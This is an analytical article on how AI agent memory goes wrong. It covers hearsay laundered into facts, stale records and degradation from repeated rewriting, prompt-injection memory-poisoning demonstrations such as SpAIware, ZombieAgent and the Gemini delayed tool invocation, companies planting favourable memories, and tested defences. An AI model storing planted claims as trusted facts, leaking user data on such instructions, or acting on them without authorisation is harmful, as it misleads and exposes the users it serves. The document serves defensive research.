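When Kwon made Alice an admin but supplied an unhedged claim that she was only a viewer, all three models tested wrongly denied her access every time. A tendency to grant requests therefore does not explain the results.

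Some expressions of doubt had little effect. Four of the five models granted as many requests when Alice was "reportedly" an admin as when the claim was stated as fact, and Llama granted 68%. In the explanations that Kwon examined, GPT-4o-mini and Llama never mentioned the doubt when they granted access, while Sonnet mentioned it in 18 of 19 grants. Such explanations may not reveal how a model reached its decision, but they suggest that overlooking doubt and accepting weak evidence can lead to the same action. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, wrongly granted only 5% of requests on average across three hearsay wordings, including "reportedly".

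### When a true record goes out of date

The same harm can occur without an attacker. Kwon wrote sessions in which someone correctly mentions that Alice has become an admin and the conversation then moves on. Her promotion is later reversed. When the reversal came up in the same session, Mem0 and LangMem updated their records, and an agent running on Sonnet 4.6 wrongly granted none of 16 requests. When the session never mentioned the reversal, both products kept the promotion in all four sessions. The agent then wrongly granted 69% of requests with Mem0's records and 75% with LangMem's.

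A word-for-word record would also have been out of date, so the summary did not cause this error. But a summary can make the age of a fact harder to see. Mem0's record gave an approximate date for the promotion, which a careful agent could use to question it. LangMem's record placed it "last week", which is no longer accurate when read a week later.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested outdated memories more broadly, with 400 scenarios about everyday topics. Models often accepted an outdated assumption when the user's question contained it. They also struggled to recognise that one change can make related memories invalid. For example, a user who moves to another city has probably stopped going to the gym mentioned in an old note.

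### Warnings, refusals and a second source

The simplest remedy Kwon tried was to tag the remembered clearance as unverified. The table shows the results when Kwon supplied the memory directly. The last column shows how much the tag worsened results when Alice's remembered clearance was correct.

| Model | False memory, no tag: wrongly granted | False memory, tag: wrongly granted | Correct memory, tag: needlessly escalated |
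|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 18% | 42% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 33% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77% | 71% | 19% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77% | 77% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77% | 77% | 0% |

The two models that responded most to the tag when the memory was false also escalated the most requests when it was correct. The tag gave them no way to tell false memories from correct ones. Its effect also depended on the record it accompanied. With records from Mem0, the tag reduced wrongful grants from 72% to between 28% and 52%, and Sonnet did worst, although the tag had helped it most in the other test.

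A stronger instruction described the memory as known to be unreliable and required the agent to escalate any decision that depended on it. Wrongful grants fell to zero on all five models, but when the memory was correct, every model escalated every request. This is more extreme than the tainted truth effect in people, who reject only some of the true details. However, the agents were following the instruction, which effectively required them to escalate every request because Alice's clearance was the only information they had to decide on.

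Kwon then gave three of the models a second source, a staff directory that listed Alice's real clearance. All three decided every request correctly and escalated none, whether or not the memory was right, even when it was a flat claim with no warning. Kwon concludes that no important decision should rest on a single memory.

That is sensible advice, but the experiment made the directory reliable by design. An agent could have got everything right by ignoring its memory and following the directory. In a harder test, the directory would sometimes be out of date, and the agent would have to work out which source to believe.

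Kwon alone built all of these scenarios, giving each request a known right answer, and ran the models at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model choose its most likely output. The percentages therefore describe how these models handled these scenarios, not how often such errors happen in practice. Flat claims still led to far more wrongful grants than doubtful claims did when Kwon allowed three models more random variation. In a second task, about approving expenses, naming a source still made no difference, but the word "probably" had no effect on two of the five models.

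### How often summaries lose the source

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested laundering on a larger scale in *When Memory Becomes Authority*. They built 350 pairs of conversations. The user states a claim directly in one version of each pair, while in the other the claim comes only from another source, such as a tool, a third party or the assistant, and the user never adopts it. Seven models then wrote memories from the conversations under seven sets of instructions, most adapted from real memory systems.

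In 48 of the 49 combinations, some claims that the user had never adopted gained authority, for example by becoming facts about the user or standing rules. The other combination stored none of these claims. On average, 17.8% of the claims gained authority, 8.2% kept their source, and the models never stored the other 74%. The overall rate was low mainly because the models left out most of the claims, and about two-thirds of those they did store gained authority. When the researchers required the models to store the claim, the share that gained authority under a basic set of instructions rose from 21.6% to 55.8%.

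Zhan and colleagues also gave agents the claims with their sources removed. The agents took the corresponding action in 50% of cases where the user had not authorised it and 49% of cases where the user had. Stating the source in the text reduced unauthorised actions to 40.5%, a modest effect but larger than Kwon usually found. A general warning that memory might be unreliable cut both kinds of action to 26%, so the agents acted less often but were no better at distinguishing authorised actions from unauthorised ones. A separate label stating what each memory could authorise reduced unauthorised actions to 5.8%, while agents still took authorised actions in 54% of cases. This result is encouraging for labels enforced by software.

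Sometimes a stored summary loses the fact that the agent itself was the source. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an assistant offers to decline all future sales pitches, and the user changes the subject without agreeing. When another pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should ask before declining it. The researchers tested two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, on two models. Of the ignored proposals that the agents stored, they recorded 86% to 100% as confirmed information or facts about the user.

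Ranjan and colleagues found a related error within a single conversation, when models attributed their own words to an outside source. Chen and colleagues' results also suggest that rewriting is only part of the problem. They gave Qwen3.8-Flash the full conversation history and tested it on matched cases in which the user had either accepted or ignored the same proposal. The model handled both cases correctly in only 14% of pairs. When agents had the full history, 71% of their errors occurred even though the evidence they needed was accessible.

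The amount of laundering also depends on what people say to the agent. In *FACTWASH*, Kwon examined faulty memories from two kinds of text. In conversations written to contain hearsay, 11 of 20 faulty memories had lost a doubt, a source, a "not" or a limit on the claim. In real business emails, only 2 of 29 had. Most of the others contained something the model had invented or inferred, such as a working relationship between two people who had only received the same question. Kwon labelled the memories alone and, when relabelling 40 of the emails, gave the same label 70% of the time. The difference between the two kinds of text is large enough to remain despite some labelling errors, but the exact rates are uncertain.

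### Writing the doubt into the record

A memory system can also try to preserve doubt when it first stores a claim. When Kwon told the model that extracts facts to preserve hedges and attributions, wrongful grants based on doubtful claims fell from 45% to 10%. Confident statements remained confident, and the agent still acted on them. Zhan and colleagues required models to store a claim along with its speaker and any uncertainty, and the upgrade rate fell from 55.8% to 9.9%, with almost no loss of claims. These instructions can't stop an attacker who states a lie confidently, because there is no doubt to preserve.

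The doubt must also survive later compression. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) wrote 60 claims in two forms. One gave the source and degree of certainty in brackets after the claim, and the other put them in labelled fields. Two models then compressed the notes under tight word limits. Haiku 4.5 preserved the doubt in 30% of notes with fields and 14% of notes with brackets. Sonnet 4.5 preserved it in 56% of notes with fields and 41% of notes with brackets. Kwon registered a prediction before repeating the test on Haiku with 60 new claims, and the difference was again about 16 points.

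Labelled fields did worst when sources disagreed, because a single field had to hold two conflicting accounts. Even with fields, Haiku left out the doubt or the whole claim in most notes. Preserving doubt is useful only if the agent acts on it, which this experiment did not test.

### Memories that get worse with updating

Many systems revise their notes repeatedly, so small losses can build up. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, followed notes through several rounds of rewriting. When the model Gemma first extracted the notes, 8% misstated when something happened and 16% misstated whether it was planned, uncertain or real. By the fourth round, the figures had risen to 70% and 78%, and for Qwen both exceeded 90%. The set of notes and some settings changed between rounds, so repeated rewriting may not explain the whole increase. A single rewrite can also cause this kind of error.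 In one unedited example, it turned a woman's hope of founding a sports academy into a statement that she was actively building it.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, studied lessons that agents draw from completed tasks. They gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to 19 visual puzzles it had already solved without any memory, and had it write general lessons from them. When the model revised its lessons after every puzzle, it solved only 10 of the 19 after ten rounds, compared with 18 when it wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once.

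The fall from 19 to 10 probably overstates the damage, because a model may fail a puzzle it has solved before. In ten repeat runs, accuracy averaged 70% with lessons written all at once and 56% with lessons revised after every puzzle. On a wider set of 33 puzzles that the model could solve at least sometimes, it averaged 58.5% without memory and 38.5% with a memory built from correct solutions and updated over ten rounds.

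To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues limited what the model could do at each update. The table shows GPT-5.4's accuracy on new puzzles of the same types after it worked through 400 examples one at a time.

| What the model kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No memory | 38.6% |
| Lessons it could rewrite | 43.2% |
| Lessons it could only add to | 50.0% |
| Lessons it could add or delete, but not rewrite | 64.0% |
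| Lessons it could only add to, without seeing earlier ones | 70.0% |
| The original solutions | 76.6% |

Rewriting lessons, rather than deleting them, seems to do the most harm. Hiding earlier lessons also helped, presumably because mistakes in them could not influence new ones, but it did not help when the model updated after every eight examples. The middle three figures appear to come from one run each on 50 puzzles, so the gap between 43% and 50% could be chance. The gap between rewritten lessons and the original solutions is much larger than the variation between runs.

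The damaged lessons often lost the conditions under which they applied, much as the claim about Alice's promotion lost its speaker. In an online shopping test, the researchers improved results by removing one lesson that had led the agent to keep clicking "Next" when it should have bought something.

Newer models had the same problem. When four of them managed their own memory in a coding agent, all improved at first and then declined. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and fell back to 48%, which was still better than having no memory. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 28% to 40% and then fell to 18%. Some decline from a peak is likely by chance, since the best of several noisy scores is usually partly luck, but this doesn't readily explain why DeepSeek ended below its starting point.

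Less frequent updates did less harm. GPT-5.4 reached 59% when it rewrote its lessons after every 32 examples instead of after each one. Zou's agent, which rewrote its notes only once a night, also kept most of what it had learned, although its task was to recall facts, not apply lessons to new problems.

Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the original episodes as evidence and summarising them selectively. The originals take up more space the longer an agent works, but they let someone check a summary against what was said. Keeping the originals does not by itself make an agent cautious, since four of Kwon's five models granted Alice access even when they could read the original remark.

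## Cases outside the laboratory

Real cases show whether memory errors also take hold when no researcher has arranged them, and what damage they do. Unlike the experiments, they have no comparison group, and what actually happened is often uncertain. People also hear mainly about the cases that someone noticed and published.

### The second man in Oklahoma City

On 19 April 1995, a bomb destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City, killing 168 people and injuring more than 600. Timothy McVeigh had rented the truck used in the attack from Elliott's Body Shop. Investigators also looked for a second man, whom they called John Doe 2. In *Eyewitness testimony and the Oklahoma bombing*, Memon and Wright (1999) asked what psychology could explain about that search.

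Three employees were present when McVeigh rented the truck. *When Eyewitnesses Talk*, by Wright, Memon and colleagues, reports that two of them at first thought he had been alone. The third was more confident and remembered an accomplice. After the three discussed it, the other two also came to believe he had been with someone. The FBI later decided that the "accomplice" was probably an innocent customer who rented a different truck the next day.

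The first witness seems to have made a source error. According to a caption in a Macmillan psychology textbook, he had confused men he met at the shop on different days, much as Smołka and Rubínová's participants confused details of similar missions. His colleagues, by contrast, got the idea of a second man from him.

It is less clear why the two employees repeated their colleague's account. Witnesses may repeat another person's account to avoid disagreeing, because they think the other person is more likely to be right, or because the account has become part of their own memory. Wright and colleagues present the Oklahoma case as an example of the third. But the two employees might only have trusted a confident colleague, without remembering a second man themselves.

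Experiments suggest that people sometimes knowingly repeat details they heard from someone else and sometimes believe they saw those details themselves. In a 2007 study by Gabbert, Memon and Wright, pairs of people discussed an event, then wrote separate accounts and marked anything they remembered only from the other person. They marked about half of the false details they had picked up and believed they had seen the other half themselves.

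Real witnesses have more reason than students to get the answer right, but this doesn't necessarily protect them from repeating someone else's mistake. In a 1996 experiment, Baron, Vandello and Brunsman told some participants that the police and courts would use their answers. These participants were less likely than the others to go along with someone who gave a wrong answer when the task was easy, but more likely to when it was hard, presumably because they didn't trust their own memories.

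The spread of the error also made the evidence for a second man look stronger than it was. Suppose a witness is four times as likely to report an accomplice if there was one as if there wasn't, and the odds start out even. Three independent reports raise the odds to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, a probability of about 98%. If two witnesses would have agreed with the third whatever had happened, their reports add nothing, and the odds are only 4 to 1, or 80%. Wright and colleagues therefore recommend that police ask witnesses whether they have talked to each other, and stop treating their accounts as independent if they have.

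### How often witnesses talk to each other

In 2008 Skagerberg and Wright published a survey of real witnesses who had taken part in police line-ups. Most had seen the crime with other people present, and over half of those witnesses had discussed it with the others. These discussions gave errors a chance to spread, but the survey didn't measure how often they did.

The investigation into the murder of the British television presenter Jill Dando shows why the second figure is so hard to get. Only one of the 16 witnesses at the first line-up identified the suspect, Barry George. She then shared a taxi with other witnesses and discussed her choice with them. One of them had not been confident enough to pick anyone, but after the journey felt "95% sure" that George was the man. George's conviction was overturned in 2008, but this does not establish whom the witnesses had seen. The conversation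 appears to have made that witness more confident, but nobody can say for certain that it made the witness less accurate.

### Demonstrations on ChatGPT and Gemini

Reports about agents fall into three groups: demonstrations by researchers, attempts by other people, and confirmed harm. The demonstrations are the best documented.

In May 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger told OpenAI that a web page could plant false memories in ChatGPT. OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security concern. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes a more serious version of the attack, which Rehberger reported a month later. A planted memory made ChatGPT's Mac app send the user's messages and its own replies, including those in later conversations, to an outside server. OpenAI blocked this leak in September 2024, but a web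 page or document could still create a memory at that time.

Rehberger next tested Google's Gemini, which generally avoided using its memory tool while handling untrusted material. A misleading document got around this restriction if the user continued the conversation, and Gemini then stored several false details, including that the user was 102 years old. Rehberger reported the problem in December 2024. According to Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, Google judged its likelihood and impact to be low.

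Google had some grounds for its rating, since the user had to open a hostile document and keep talking to Gemini, which displays a notice when it saves a memory. But the rating was a judgement and did not measure how often such attacks happen.

Techzine reports that Google restricted Gemini's ability to display links, which had provided a way to leak data, but did not solve the underlying problem of hostile instructions in documents. Google and other developers also limited automatic changes to long-term memory. These changes closed a route for stealing data but left at least part of the original weakness in place. Those priorities are sensible if theft is the main danger, but they do less for a user whose assistant gives bad advice because of a false note in its memory.

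Later demonstrations suggest the problem persisted. In Radware's *ZombieAgent*, a shared file caused ChatGPT to save instructions that made it leak data before answering each new question. SecurityWeek's *'ZombieAgent' Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* describes this as a bypass of ChatGPT's existing protections. Pulipaka and colleagues' attacks on public chat websites, described earlier, also succeeded in most trials.

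One success shows that an attack is possible on a real product. It is weak evidence of how often users are affected, because the researcher writes the attack, plays the victim and can keep trying until something works. Rehberger, for example, had to find another version of the ChatGPT attack after the original stopped working in July 2024.

### Companies that want assistants to remember them

The clearest evidence of attempts to poison agent memory outside research comes from Microsoft (2026). Its security team spent 60 days reviewing links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, written to make an assistant remember a company favourably. Many were behind buttons for summarising a page. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a request already filled in, part of which was an instruction to treat the company as a trusted source in future.

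The companies were real businesses in fields such as finance, health and law, and one sold security products. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that promise to make websites more visible in AI answers. This is more like aggressive advertising than hacking, and it closely resembles the café owner's supposed preference for Northgate.

Microsoft lists separating user instructions from outside content among the protections for its Copilot assistant. That may not help much here, because the company's request also reaches the assistant as if the user had typed it.

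Microsoft counted distinct prompts, not how many people clicked on them or how many memories assistants saved. It reports that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. Its examples of harm, such as a business that collapses after bad investment advice, are hypothetical.

The search may also have missed less obvious attempts. Every prompt Microsoft found included words such as "remember" or "in future conversations", and it advises other security teams to search for such words. If its own researchers searched in the same way, they would have missed prompts without those words.

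### Searches of the web and GitHub

Researchers have also run larger searches for any hidden or embedded instructions to AI systems, not just those aimed at memory. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, examined 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 12,075 such instructions, or about ten per million. They found about 3,300 more through two other search services. Most were meant to disrupt AI systems, protect content or detect bots. None of the study's categories covers planting a memory.

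Khodayari and colleagues found 542 instructions that try to force an AI system to cite a particular source, the category closest to Microsoft's cases. All 542 came from just two hosts, so counting instructions can make a practice look much more widespread than counting the organisations behind it. When the researchers tested the instructions on 13 models, the models complied in at most 8% of trials for any type of page, and far less often when the page's structure was preserved.

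In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched GitHub, a site where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. Among 142.7 million discussion items, they found 43 attacks, or about one in 3.3 million, in text that agents can read but people cannot see on the page. Nineteen attacks tried to steal secrets, 16 to make an agent do something else for the attacker, and eight to forge an agent's decision. Again, planting a memory was not a category.

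When Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks on five models, one small model carried out 19% of them. Their study counted attempts and did not establish whether any had worked on the real projects. Nakibly and Babo also could not always tell attackers from security researchers, because six of the attacks sent data to services that security researchers often use for testing.

Their search shows that automatic counts can be unreliable. Of the items that reached manual review, a language model labelled 1,019 as attacks, but the reviewers confirmed only 32. Another 101 were notes that projects had written for their own agents.

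Such notes were the most common finding, with 1,519 in 178 projects. Agents use them to claim tasks, pass on work and record what they have done, so the notes work rather like a shared memory. Their rate in new items rose from 1.9 per million in June 2026 to 10.1 per million in September. Forty-seven notes recorded an approval, a change that was ready to merge or a check that someone had bypassed. Anyone who can comment on a project could post an imitation, although Nakibly and Babo saw no attack that copied a project's real notes. They did not test whether the agents check who wrote a note before acting on it.

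Google also scanned an archive of the public web and found a 32% increase in malicious instructions between November 2025 and February 2026. The archive leaves out major social media sites, and the instructions it contained were mostly simple. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint, which did its own search, found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

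These searches would probably miss the Northgate line, which is a false statement in plain view with no command attached. Khodayari and colleagues looked for phrases typical of commands, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, and Nakibly and Babo looked for hidden text. Zhang and colleagues' experiments with forum posts showed that statements like the Northgate line can still end up in an agent's memory, so low counts of hidden commands offer only limited reassurance.

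### How common harmful memory poisoning is

Nobody has measured how common harmful memory poisoning is. None of the reports described here identifies a user or company that suffered a loss because of a planted memory. This could mean that such harm is rare, or that victims seldom trace a bad recommendation to a note saved weeks earlier.

Some widely reported warnings can be mistaken for evidence of incidents. In August 2026, Forcepoint published Faizan's *Beyond Prompt Injection*, which analyzes a travel assistant that remembers a fake booking company. IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* called the technique a huge security risk, while TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* more accurately described the analysis as a threat model. Faizan calls the accompanying simulation a concept, not a full attack. The simulation's vulnerable "agent" is a short program,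 without a language model, that repeats whatever it has stored. The program was certain to fail, so the simulation illustrates the danger but doesn't test it. In November 2026, O'Flaherty's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* still presented memory poisoning as something researchers were warning about.

Incident databases do not supply the missing evidence either. The OECD runs a monitor that automatically summarises news about AI incidents. Its entry *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) attributes the practice to more than 50 companies, but Microsoft had counted about 50 prompts from 31 companies. The entry also treats the attempts as having caused indirect harm, which Microsoft did not measure. The monitor includes Rehberger's demonstration as well, under *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025), so a count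 of its entries would combine demonstrations with real attempts.

The laboratory experiments estimate how likely planted content is to change what a particular agent does. Estimating the number of harmful cases also requires knowing how often agents encounter such content and how often the resulting action does harm. Microsoft's count suggests that agents do encounter it, but not how often, and the chance of harm is unknown. Multiplying a laboratory success rate by the number of people who use AI assistants would therefore give a meaningless figure.

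Researchers could measure at least part of this by examining real memories. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a study of health privacy, analysed 7,051 memory updates in ChatGPT logs. Only 4.6% followed a direct command from the user, and the system made the rest automatically. This weakens Microsoft's advice that users delete any memories they don't remember creating, because they never asked for most of their saved memories.

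A similar study could trace each note to the text it came from and count the notes that record a claim from a web page or document as the user's own view. It would also have to check whether those notes changed what the assistant did in later conversations.

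## Trials of safeguards for agent memory

Developers can test safeguards without knowing how common harmful memory poisoning is. Most of these safeguards rely on provenance, a record of where a stored item came from and how it changed. The system can show the model a label, for example that the Northgate note came from a catalogue, but this protects the café owner only if the model acts on the label. Alternatively, the software around the model can enforce a rule that works even if the model ignores the label, such as refusing to place an order based on that note until the owner approves it.

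### Labels shown to the model and rules enforced by software

In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) compared labels and rules on six models. Each model acted as an office assistant that handled details about twenty invented companies, such as payout accounts and billing contacts. Motwani ran each model five times, with 60 sessions per run. The user stated some details directly, and others came from honest documents. Each run also included 30 false items in outside documents, or 150 per model. Some were instructions to send material to an outside address, some contradicted the user, and some supplied a detail the user had never given.

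In the first condition, which had no defence, notes carried no source. In the second, the software labelled the user's statements as trusted. It labelled as untrusted anything the model wrote after reading an outside document in the same session. The model could see these labels but could ignore them. In the third condition, the software also stopped untrusted notes from starting an action. If a request needed an untrusted value, a prompt showed the value and its source to a simulated user, who approved every correct value and one in ten false ones.

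The table shows the share of false items that led to a wrong action.

| Model | No defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Labels alone were nearly enough for Sonnet, Luna, Gemini and Haiku, but clearly not for Terra and Llama. Haiku hardly needed them because it saved only 6% of the false items.

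The models differed most when they had no trusted note to use. In all 990 cases where a model could see both a trusted and an untrusted note and used one of them, it used the trusted one. When a request called for an action and only untrusted notes were available, Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku never used them, while Luna used them in 10% of cases, Terra in 68% and Llama in 99%. There would be no trusted alternative to the Northgate note either.

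These differences may help explain why Kwon's "unverified" tag did little for some models while Zhan and colleagues' more specific labels worked well.

Enforcement protected all six models. The remaining 5% for Llama came entirely from false values that the simulated user approved. It rose to 15% when the user approved half of the false values and fell to zero when the user approved none. Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku never proposed an untrusted value for an action, so even a careless user had no false values to approve.

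The attacks were simple templates that didn't adapt to the defence, and the system looked up notes by exact topic instead of by similarity. A determined attacker would probably do better against undefended models and models that only saw labels. The enforced rules work the same however an attack is worded, but they rely on people reading the prompts, and no real people took part.

### What labels cost when nobody is attacking

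Genuine information also comes from outside, as when a supplier emails a new account number. Motwani therefore repeated the runs without false items. The table's first three columns of figures show how many requests each model completed correctly without involving the user. The last three show what happened to most of the other requests when the software enforced the labels.

| Model | No defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced | Correct after a prompt | Detail lost | Needless question |
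|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 93% | 86% | 10% | 4% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | 75% | 86% | 0% | 2% | 12% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95% | 82% | 86% | 1% | 7% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 98% | 90% | 86% | 6% | 6% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 70% | 86% | 0% | 1% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89% | 75% | 86% | 0% | 5% | 9% |

All six models reached 86% under enforcement because of how Motwani built the test. Each run had 105 requests with a known right answer and 15 honest details from outside. The agent had to involve the user the first time it needed each detail, which accounts for the other 14% (15 of 105). The system then stored the detail as the user's own statement, so how often the agent has to involve the user depends on how many outside facts it uses, not on how many requests it handles. A café that always orders from the same four suppliers would answer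 about four questions, however often it ordered.

Careful models asked the user even when they had the right detail in memory. Llama never asked, so the software prompted the user about ten times per 100 requests. These prompts are probably less work for the user than a model's questions, since they show the value and its source. Llama's success rate was 96% if requests completed after a prompt count as successes.

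Untrusted notes expired after 20 sessions, which limited how long false ones could stay in memory but also removed true ones. Some details were lost for reasons other than the defence. Luna, for example, saved none of the eight genuine payout accounts that arrived in documents, with or without labels.

Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku completed fewer requests with labels alone than with enforcement, because of how the system merged notes. Every five sessions, it merged notes on the same topic, keeping the newest value but the lowest trust level and the earliest expiry date among them. A user's answer could therefore become untrusted by merging with an untrusted note, so the model asked again. More than half of Gemini's exchanges with the user (80 of 155) concerned information the user had already supplied.

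Merging notes did more damage during an attack. With labels alone, Sonnet could not find the necessary detail in 12% of requests, compared with 2% under enforcement, which kept trusted and untrusted notes apart. Motwani reports that Zhan and colleagues found that task success fell to about 5% when a merged memory took the most restrictive label of any of its sources.

The simulated user always knew the right answer. A real user might look up an account number in the same false email that misled the agent, and the system would then store the false number as a trusted statement.

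### Trust based on how an item arrived

Aegis, an open-source memory system, also sets trust by channel. It assigns higher trust to the user's messages and the system's settings than to web pages, tool results and notes from other agents (Karunanidhi, 2026, *Utility Under Attack*). The software can do this automatically, based on how each item arrived.

Channel trust is useful for deciding what an agent may do based on an item, but it doesn't show whether the item is true. An outsider could have written a price in a catalogue, so the agent has good reason to check it before spending money, even though the price may be right. A café owner is a more trusted source but can still misremember the shop's opening hours.

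### Screening what the agent saves

Other safeguards inspect the content of memories. Karunanidhi tested Aegis's screening on LongMemEval, a set of questions about long chat histories. For each of 120 questions, a language model wrote three short exchanges that gave a wrong answer. One set gave the number of a user's Spotify playlists as 15 instead of 20. The 360 false memories made up about 1.2% of the store but reduced the agent's accuracy from 85% to 30%.

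Aegis rejected none of the false memories, because nothing in their wording was suspicious. To reject the claim about playlists, it would have needed data on how many the user had. In a separate test, the same software had caught 83% of hidden instructions but also flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences that contained suspicious words.

Screening can work better when it would be dangerous for the agent to act on the content. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) attacked five memory systems with emails and calendar invitations. One message told the agent to copy an outside address into correspondence with a client. Without a defence, the systems stored about 98% of the attacks, and the average activation rate, or how often a planted memory changed what the agent did, was about 60%.

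Ordinary detectors missed many of these messages. A ChatGPT model asked to look for injected instructions caught 85% of the blunt messages but only 6% of the polite ones. A model trained to filter out injections caught none of either kind.

Torres and colleagues built a defence called AM-Sentry that checks content before the agent saves it and again when the agent retrieves it. Before saving, a language model scores the content on seven points, such as whether it could change the agent's behaviour, who sent it and whether it contradicts other memories. The software rejects anything with too high a risk of harm or too low an overall score. A second model then looks for signs that the text manipulated the first. At retrieval, another check removes a memory if it is irrelevant, contradicts trusted information, or contains an instruction from an untrusted source.

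The strictest saving policy let through an average of about 15% of the polite attacks with GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Flash, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the retrieval check reduced overall attack success to under 12% for the first three models and about 20% for Llama.

The safeguards made the agents only slightly less useful. Torres and colleagues tested the agents on a simulated working week that included honest changes, such as extended deadlines. In their most detailed results, which are for the memory system A-Mem, the strictest settings typically lowered a score for how closely answers matched the correct ones by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agents chose the right tool about as often as before. The main exception was Llama, which blocked honest and malicious messages indiscriminately under the simplest saving policy.

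These measures leave out the time and expense of the extra model calls. The researchers chose the scoring weights by intuition, and the attackers did not know about the defence. Even so, the result differs from Karunanidhi's because a change to who receives a client's email is visibly risky, while a wrong number of playlists is not. The screen can therefore reject the email change without having to determine whether the client asked for it.

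### Ranking trusted notes higher

If false notes get into the store, the system can still try to retrieve trusted ones first. Aegis adds together several scores for each note, mainly its similarity to the question and the trust level of its channel:

score = wₛ × similarity + wₜ × trust + smaller terms

The weights wₛ and wₜ set how much similarity and trust count toward the score. In Karunanidhi's test, the false memories had a trust score of 0 and the genuine conversation had 0.7. If we ignore the smaller terms, a genuine memory ranks above a false one only if the false memory's advantage in similarity is less than 0.7 × wₜ / wₛ.

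| Setting | wₛ | wₜ | Similarity advantage it can overcome | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trust ranking | – | – | – | 30.0% |
| Default | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.175 | 31.7% |
| Higher trust weight | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.544 | 47.5% |

The false memories repeated the wording of the questions, which gave them an advantage of 0.32 over the genuine evidence. The default weights did not offset this advantage. Accuracy rose from 30% to 31.7%, a change that could easily have been due to chance. The higher trust weight helped, but accuracy remained far below the original 85%.

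Only the false memories had been labelled untrusted in this test, so the ranking might have worked just because the label identified every one of them. Karunanidhi therefore labelled harmless memories, about 19% of the store, as untrusted too and repeated the attack. The higher weight raised accuracy from 32% to 70%. This overstates the benefit of the defence, because none of the harmless untrusted memories contained an answer, so ranking them lower also removed distractions.

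A further test had no false memories, but the genuine answers had arrived through an untrusted channel. The agent answered 86% of questions correctly without trust ranking and 4% with trust ranking at the higher weight. The ranking had pushed all the relevant evidence out of the results. In most cases the agent said it didn't know, which is safer than giving a false answer but makes the memory useless for those questions.

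An attacker can also word a false note to match a likely question more closely than a genuine document written for other purposes would. With the higher weight, false memories still made up 8.8% of the retrieved text in the original attack, but no genuine evidence from untrusted sources got through in the later test. The two tests used different memory stores, but the comparison suggests that this kind of ranking can suppress genuine evidence from untrusted sources more thoroughly than it suppresses carefully worded false memories.

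Karunanidhi argues that no weight would work for this kind of score, because any weight strong enough to stop the attack would also exclude legitimate evidence from untrusted channels. The argument is plausible but rests partly on arithmetic, since the experiment tried only two settings. Karunanidhi suggests limiting the share of retrieved text that can come from untrusted channels, but has not tested this.

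### Putting a ceiling on trust

In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, Singh (2026) tested a memory system that stores probabilities instead of single facts. The system might record that a company's database is probably PostgreSQL but possibly MongoDB, and update those probabilities with each new report.

The system needs to know how reliable each report is. It can estimate this from the wording, since people often say "maybe" or "I think" when they are unsure. But an attacker can choose the wording. Singh's system gave an average reliability of 0.96 to false reports in the style of "Confirmed: the database is now MongoDB, verified", compared with 0.25 for hedged ones. Singh therefore capped the score at a limit set by the channel:

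reliability = the lower of (channel trust, confidence of the wording)

The cap works because the system weights each report by its reliability. When the system is choosing between two values, a report with reliability r multiplies the odds of the reported value by r / (1 − r). A reliability of 0.9 multiplies the odds by 9, and a reliability of 0.5 leaves them unchanged. A reliability of 0.2 divides them by 4, so the report counts as evidence against the value it supports, and repeating it lowers the odds further.

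In Singh's simulation, four trusted reports established a belief, and up to 50 false reports from a channel with a trust level of 0.2 never overturned it. When the memory kept only the latest value, a single false report overturned the belief. When it followed the majority, three false reports did not overturn the belief, but ten did.

The protection held for channels with trust up to 0.5 and failed above about 0.55. If four trusted reports each have a reliability of 0.9, for example, together they give odds of 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1. Fifty false reports at 0.55 outweigh them, because they multiply the opposing odds by (0.55 / 0.45)⁵⁰, or about 22,800. The safe limit also depends on how many values are possible, and with three, the same formula lowers it to one-third.

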